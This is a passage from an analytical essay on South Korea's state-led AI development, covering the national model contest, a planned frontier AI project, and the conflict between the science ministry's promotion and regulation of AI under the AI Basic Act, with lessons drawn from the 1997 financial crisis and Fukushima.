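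The ministry explained that Motif had scored somewhat lower on usability and applicability. These are reasonable criteria, because a model that companies find hard to use won't do much for industry. The ministry said it had agreed the criteria with the teams and published them, but it kept each team's scores secret. Motif asked whether users had known whose model they were testing, and said it wanted an explanation rather than its place back. The other three teams were still the only contestants in October.

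Some people suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the tests. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, reports that the ministry asked the index's makers to check, and they found no sign of systematic memorisation. A vice-minister described Motif as a company with a small research staff. Motif's result suggests that skill can matter more than size, though a single contest can't establish this.

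The dispute shows how hard it is to replace exports as a measure of success. *Industrial Policy Revisited* (Breznitz and Gingrich, 2025) points out that policies aimed at new technology have fewer clear measures of success than export promotion had, and a higher risk of failure. AI benchmarks are more objective than a minister's opinion, but their rankings depend heavily on which tests officials choose. LG had the best benchmark result in January, 33.6 points out of 40, but the lowest index score in August.

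In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, 서 (2026) reports that Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University was among the experts who suggested repairs. Lee proposed measuring usability through response times, running costs and compatibility with other software. He also wanted to use the foreign index only as a pass mark or limit it to 20–30 percent of the total, so that public money would not be spent on climbing a foreign leaderboard. The August contest already gave the index a weight of 25 percent, so his usability proposal is the more useful one.

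### From a contest to a pooled project

By September the government doubted the contest's design. Bae said the evaluation system lagged behind global standards, and newspapers reported that his ministry might cancel the final round. The ministry decided to continue the contest but also announced a separate frontier project. Officials said that AI competition had entered a different phase after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

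*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion of the plan's 4.7 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion is for training data. The government would invest by buying shares, possibly in a company created for the purpose, and private investors would have to match its money. Companies in the contest had told the ministry that competing at the frontier required pooled resources. Their argument is reasonable, since dividing 10,000 GPUs among five teams would leave each with 2,000. But pooling would also leave officials without rival teams whose results they could compare.

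The two programmes also overlap. The contest is due to name its two finalists in February 2027, and the frontier project is due to start in March. The ministry may also choose the project's lead developer in February, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026). The finalists could join the project or adapt their existing models for particular industries. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that anyone would choose the contest's models once a better Korean one existed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University asks the government to define its goal, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

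The goal needs defining. Ministers speak of a model among the world's best, but the project's stated rivals are the leading Chinese open models. Matching those models would still be catch-up and is a more realistic aim for $3.5 billion plus matching funds.

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026 (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*). A day later, people in industry and universities urged the state to buy Korean AI as well as pay for its development (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). Government purchases would give the developers income and experience, but they would not replace the discipline of exports, because a ministry may buy a domestic model for reasons other than its quality.

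### China, memory chips and the case for deployment

China offers the best evidence that a follower can get close to the frontier. Its leading models trail the American ones by months. But private money paid for much of this progress. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba financed Qwen from its own business. Frey describes DeepSeek as a firm without strong political connections and thinks such firms are the most innovative in China.

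The Chinese state still helped. It educated many of the engineers, and funds owned by city governments invested in another developer, Zhipu. The main American chatbots also do not serve the Chinese market. China's record therefore supports the view that catch-up in AI is possible, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that officials should pick a developer and direct capital to it.

South Korea is stronger in high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of chips that feed data quickly to AI processors. Samsung and SK Hynix controlled about 90 percent of that market in May 2025, according to The Diplomat (2025), and Chanlett-Avery and Lee give a similar share. Memory also meets the conditions of catch-up better than AI models do, because customers specify what they need and test the product themselves. Samsung's latest memory passed Google's quality test in December 2025, which helped Samsung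 win more than triple its previous supply volume for 2026. This is close to the export discipline of the 1970s, except that South Korean firms now lead the industry.

*AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that using AI throughout an economy now matters more than inventing better models, and that South Korea can contribute chips and advanced manufacturing. Draudt-Véjares and Lee similarly think that a narrow focus on frontier models undervalues countries that are good at applying AI, for example in robots and factories.

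The science ministry's budget proposal for 2027 instead favoured models. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reports that it would give top-level models and technology 5.6 trillion of 9.4 trillion won, or 59 percent. AI services and their use would receive 1.9 trillion. Data centres, AI for robots and machines, and AI chips would together receive 0.8 trillion, or 8 percent. Part of the gap between models and chips is reasonable, because Samsung and SK Hynix can finance their own factories, while a new model developer cannot fund its own work.

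Bae's main argument for a domestic frontier model is that countries without one could fall much further behind, and he also mentions the need to respond to cyberattacks. On this view the project is partly insurance against losing access to foreign AI, so a government might want it even if it never paid for itself. The steel mills, by contrast, eventually had to sell their steel abroad. A model built as insurance would also only have to be good enough to rely on in an emergency, even if it didn't match the best in the world.

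Frey's history counts against pooling everything in one national project. He argues that central direction works well for spreading known technology but badly when nobody knows which approach will succeed. By 1980, Japan's coordinated manufacturers had made its car workers 17 percent more productive than American ones, but the same close ties between firms slowed the country's move into software. The Soviet Union built a rival to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, but officials in Moscow controlled its research. Frey concludes that leaving AI to a few national champions is a mistake.

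Frey's evidence from AI has held up less well. He noted that language models had grown 10,000-fold in five years and still scored only about 5 percent on ARC, a test of reasoning. Later OpenAI models scored far higher and also made large gains on a harder version of the test. New training methods contributed to this progress along with scale, so it does not show that computing power alone was enough. But the progress came from one of the very large companies whose dominance he thought would stifle innovation.

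His argument about new entrants holds up better. OpenAI and Anthropic were both start-ups not long ago, DeepSeek came from outside China's established technology companies, and Motif beat two of South Korea's largest business groups on the index after joining the contest late. South Korea's ministry says it wants start-ups, universities and large firms to play leading roles in the frontier project. If the project ends up with a single company, newcomers will need another way to get computing power, or the government may never find out that one of them has a better method.

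## Crony capitalism and the state as both promoter and regulator of AI

South Korea's science ministry plans to finance a frontier AI developer, perhaps as a part-owner, and it also enforces the country's AI safety rules. Many observers blamed the Asian financial crisis of 1997 on similarly close ties between government and business. They described South Korea and its neighbours as crony capitalist economies, in which access to credit, licences and bailouts depended more on political ties than on performance. In AI the worry is more about safety than debt, because a ministry that wants its chosen developers to succeed may not look hard for their faults.

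### How a guarantee encourages bad loans

Krugman (1998), in *What Happened to Asia?*, explained how political ties could lead to a crash. Investors lent cheaply to Asian banks and finance companies because they expected governments to repay them if those firms failed. Governments had rarely promised this, but many of the firms' owners had strong political connections, and the expectation mostly proved right. Supervision was weak, so the owners could take large risks with the money. The result was moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss.

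In Krugman's example, the owner of a finance company raises $100 million from investors who feel protected, and puts in none of his own money. He can choose an investment that is certain to return $107 million, or one that returns either $120 million or $80 million with equal probability. The risky investment returns only $100 million on average, so the safe one is better for the economy. But the owner chooses the risky one because he keeps the $20 million profit if it succeeds and walks away if it fails, which earns him an average of $10 million, compared with $7 million from the safe investment.

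The example depends on the owner having nothing to lose, which Krugman listed as a simplification. If the owner had to supply more than $6 million of the $100 million himself, and his money covered any losses first, he would do better with the safe investment. Bank supervisors require owners to put up capital partly for this reason.

Lenders with government guarantees also drive up prices. Suppose a plot of land will yield a rent of 100 with a probability of one third, and otherwise 25. The expected rent is 50, but lenders who can walk away from losses will compete until they pay 100. If the land yields two such rents, one after the other, they'll pay 200. If the first rent is only 25 and the government, having paid for one rescue, refuses to promise another, the land resells for 50 instead of 100, and the lenders lose 125 instead of 75. Falling prices expose more bad loans, so a disappointing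 year can lead to a collapse.

### South Korea in 1997

South Korea had borrowed heavily abroad, and much of the debt was short-term. Its foreign debt rose from $44 billion in 1993 to $120 billion in September 1997, according to *Interpreting the Korean Crisis* (Chang, Park and Yoo, 1998). By the end of 1996, 58 percent of the debt was due within a year. In mid-1997 the country owed foreign banks $70 billion in short-term loans, about twice its foreign exchange reserves, according to *The Onset of the East Asian Financial Crisis* (Radelet and Sachs, 2000).

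The chaebol were also deep in debt. The thirty largest owed 3.9 times their shareholders' equity, compared with 1.6 times for American companies, according to John Mathews's chapter in Chang, Palma and Whittaker's *Financial Liberalization and the Asian Crisis* (2001). In January 1997 the steelmaker Hanbo collapsed with debts of more than 5 trillion won. Its founder had bribed banks to keep lending, and the scandal reached the president's closest aides. Five more chaebol went bankrupt that year, including the owner of the carmaker Kia, and in November the government asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for a rescue.

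### Whether the developmental state was to blame

Chang and his co-authors thought the crisis happened because South Korea had stopped being a developmental state. The government of Kim Young-sam, which took office in 1993, abandoned five-year planning and made it much easier to borrow abroad. Long-term foreign loans still needed the finance ministry's permission but short-term loans did not, which encouraged short-term borrowing, the more dangerous kind. The government also licensed 24 new merchant banks and barely supervised them. On the eve of the crisis, 64 percent of the merchant banks' foreign borrowing was short-term while 85 percent of their lending was long-term, a mismatch that Chang and his co-authors say the government apparently didn't know about.

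Officials had also stopped limiting how many firms could expand in the same industry. Samsung got a licence to make cars in a crowded market and built its factory in the president's home town. On this account, cronyism spread into manufacturing because the government had scrapped the published plans that had made favouritism harder.

Chang and colleagues also denied that the chaebol expected a rescue. Three of the thirty largest went bankrupt between 1990 and 1996, and when the state did help a troubled firm, its managers usually lost control or much of their freedom. That is a good answer to the claim that managers felt safe, but Krugman's argument is mainly about the people who lend to banks, who care about getting their money back, whoever runs the company afterwards. Chang and colleagues replied that foreign lenders could not have counted on an IMF rescue that nobody foresaw. But those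 lenders may still have counted on the South Korean government, which was taking over private bank debts by January 1998.

Radelet and Sachs put more weight on panic. If a country owes more within the year than it can quickly pay, each lender has a reason to pull out before the others, even if the country could eventually repay everyone. South Korea, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines received $93 billion of private foreign money in 1996 and lost $12 billion in 1997, a swing equal to 11 percent of their combined output. Foreign banks kept increasing their loans to South Korea until mid-1997, so they evidently didn't expect a crisis. This fits a panic, but it also fits Krugman's account, because lenders who expect a government to repay them have less reason to watch the borrower.

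Corruption alone can't explain the timing. In *Crony Capitalism* (2002), a comparison of South Korea and the Philippines, David Kang found that businesses exchanged money for political favours throughout South Korea's boom. He argued that the state and the chaebol could each hurt the other, which limited how much either could take.

These replies seriously weaken the claim that the developmental state had to end in a crash, but they do not defend the way South Korea supervised its lenders. A government that promotes an industry has reasons to supervise it lightly. Strict inspections slow production, and a scandal embarrasses the officials who chose the firm. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *What Caused East Asia's Financial Crisis?*, some Asian lenders could not refuse well-connected borrowers, and some badly managed firms got loans because they served a policy goal.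 After the crisis, South Korea moved financial supervision from the finance ministry and the central bank to a new commission.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

Weak supervision of a power plant can do more than financial harm. Until 2012, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power and had succeeded the ministry Johnson studied. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It found that the agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity to the plant. The commission also found that the agency knew TEPCO had taken no measures against this, but gave the company no specific instructions.

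Moving the agency to another ministry might not have been enough. A separate advisory body had told nuclear operators that they need not plan for a long power failure, then asked the operators to write the justification for that advice. The investigators also criticised the regulators for lacking expertise and therefore depending on the companies they supervised. In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a regulator outside the industry ministry.

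### What the Korean and Japanese AI laws require

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, both promotes and regulates AI. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 17 articles on developing AI technology and industry and 10 on ethics and trust. The science minister coordinates AI policy, enforces the Act and runs the AI Safety Institute, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

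The Act sets duties for three overlapping groups of AI:

| | Main duties | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound | Tell users in advance and label the output, including deepfakes | Fine for not telling users; order to correct missing labels |
| High-impact AI, used in listed areas such as health care, hiring and lending | Tell users in advance, manage risks and provide human oversight; try to assess effects on basic rights | Fine for not telling users; order to correct or stop unsafe practices |
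| High-performance AI, the most powerful models | Identify, assess and reduce risks, and report the measures to the ministry | Order to correct or stop violations |

A fine can't exceed 30 million won, or about $20,400 according to the business news site PYMNTS. The ministry can fine a company for ignoring an order but can't directly fine a developer for failing to manage a powerful model's risks. An order to suspend a service could cost a company far more than the fine. But the ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year covering investigations, corrective orders and fines, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

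The ministry chose this delay partly to help industry. In October 2025, Asia Economy, a South Korean newspaper, reported that Bae, the science minister, was considering a grace period for investigations to ease the burden on start-ups. One member of parliament wanted it to last three years. Some delay is defensible, since small companies need time to learn new rules and the ministry runs a help desk for them. Giving the developers of the most powerful models the same delay is harder to justify.

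The strictest rules may apply to few South Korean models. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, from November 2025, set the threshold for high-performance AI at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. If each GPU sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, the 1,000 GPUs planned for each finalist in the national contest would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, less than a third of the threshold. At that rate, the 10,000 GPUs of the planned frontier project would reach the threshold in under four months. The first South Korean developer to face these rules could therefore be one that the enforcing ministry finances and partly owns.

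Bae ran LG AI Research, one of the three remaining contestants, before he became minister in 2025. Evans thought that officials needed close ties with firms, and experience like Bae's helps a ministry understand the technology. His past job isn't evidence of favouritism, but it is a good reason to have someone outside the ministry check the models.

A ministry that promotes AI may also want strong laws to regulate it. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, the legal scholar Sangchul Park (2026) argues that South Korea's science ministry chose broad, EU-style rules partly to gain authority over AI before other ministries did. It put promotion and regulation in one bill to win votes from both sides. Officials privately suggested that they mainly wanted the promotion and accepted the regulation to satisfy activists and progressive lawmakers. Park is not a neutral observer, since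 he advised the ministry in 2021 against following the EU and works with the presidential AI council. Still, his account suggests that how a ministry enforces a law may be better evidence of its priorities than the law's text.

Park says the ministry's detailed rules also moved many businesses that use AI from the group with duties under the Act to the group it protects. A company that screens job applicants with another firm's AI could count as a user whom the developer must protect, although the applicants are the people most at risk. The ministry wanted to reduce overlapping rules, which Park agrees were a problem, but he thinks its solution puts duties on developers who can't control how their customers use a system.

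The changes to the Act that took effect in 2026 mostly promote AI. They created a legal basis for AI research institutes and, from 21 July, directed public bodies to consider AI products first, as 서 reports. They also added support for people who have difficulty using AI. Between 22 June and 3 August, members of parliament proposed nine more amendments, which 안 (2026) describes in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do. A third would relax the labelling rules for minor edits. All nine were still pending in August.

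*AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that in October Amazon's cloud business praised the emphasis on guidance over punishment in the first year of South Korea's AI Basic Act. A company that sells AI services naturally likes lenient enforcement, so its praise is weak evidence that the law makes AI safer.

Japan's 2025 AI law is even milder. Park describes it as soft law that relies on guidance and cooperation. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, which have a duty to cooperate, but the law contains no fines and therefore needs no grace period. The prime minister heads the body that draws up the national AI plan, so Japan combines promotion and oversight at the top of government rather than in a single ministry.

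### Growth-first policy in the United States

The United States, which Johnson contrasted with the developmental state, has also put AI growth first. The Trump administration sought a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. After the Senate removed the ban from a bill, the president ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

The administration's main safety measure is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Companies can abandon these commitments, whereas South Korea's Act gives the science ministry the legal power to stop unsafe conduct once the grace period ends.

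Very different kinds of governments therefore have reasons to regulate AI companies leniently. A developmental state has an additional conflict of interest if it puts public money into a company it has chosen.

### Safety as a condition of support

That money also gives a government influence that an ordinary regulator lacks. South Korea once made cheap credit depend on exports, and it could similarly make access to GPUs depend on safety tests. This would matter much more to a developer than the Act's fines. The frontier project's budget works out at 390 million won per GPU, and the maximum fine is less than a tenth of that.

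South Korean law already has a modest version of this idea. Article 35 requires public bodies to give priority to high-impact AI that has been assessed for its effects on basic rights. The incentive to have a system assessed could grow now that public bodies must also consider AI products first. However, a company can do the assessment itself, and the article covers what the state buys, not which developers it funds. In August, the national model contest had no separate score for safety, though the expert assessors may have considered it.

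A US export rule issued in January 2025 set a stronger condition. It would have given approved data centre operators abroad easier access to advanced American chips if they met security standards. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The standards were meant to prevent theft and diversion, so they would not have tested whether a model behaved safely. But the rule shows that a government can attach detailed technical conditions to computing power.

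Conditions on state support only work if officials are willing to enforce them. Governments find it hard to withdraw support from failing firms, and a single national project would make this harder because the ministry would have no rival developer to support instead. An independent body could help by deciding whether a model meets the conditions before the ministry releases the next payment.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

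The writers on the 1997 crisis did not discuss AI, so applying their argument to AI developers is an inference, and in some respects a poor one. Krugman's finance company gambled with other people's money, which the government had implicitly promised to repay. Private investors in South Korea's frontier project would risk their own money, so they would have good reason to avoid wasteful spending unless they expected a rescue.

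Shareholders would have less reason to prevent harm to outsiders. If criminals use a model for a cyberattack, much of the damage falls on people who never invested in it. Making shareholders put up more money does not solve this problem unless the developer must also pay for the damage. In this respect, an AI developer is more like the owner of a nuclear plant than like a bank.

Financial supervisors also had a clearer task than AI regulators do. In 1997 they could have compared South Korea's short-term foreign debts with its reserves and seen the danger. AI has no equally simple measure of risk, and a model can pass a safety test and still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested. Expertise is therefore more important in regulating AI, and much of it is inside the companies.

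Many South Koreans use American and Chinese models that their government did not fund. The ministry has no financial stake in those developers and may supervise them more strictly than the domestic developers it supports. Comparing how it treats foreign and domestic models after the grace period ends will be a good test of whether promotion has weakened enforcement.
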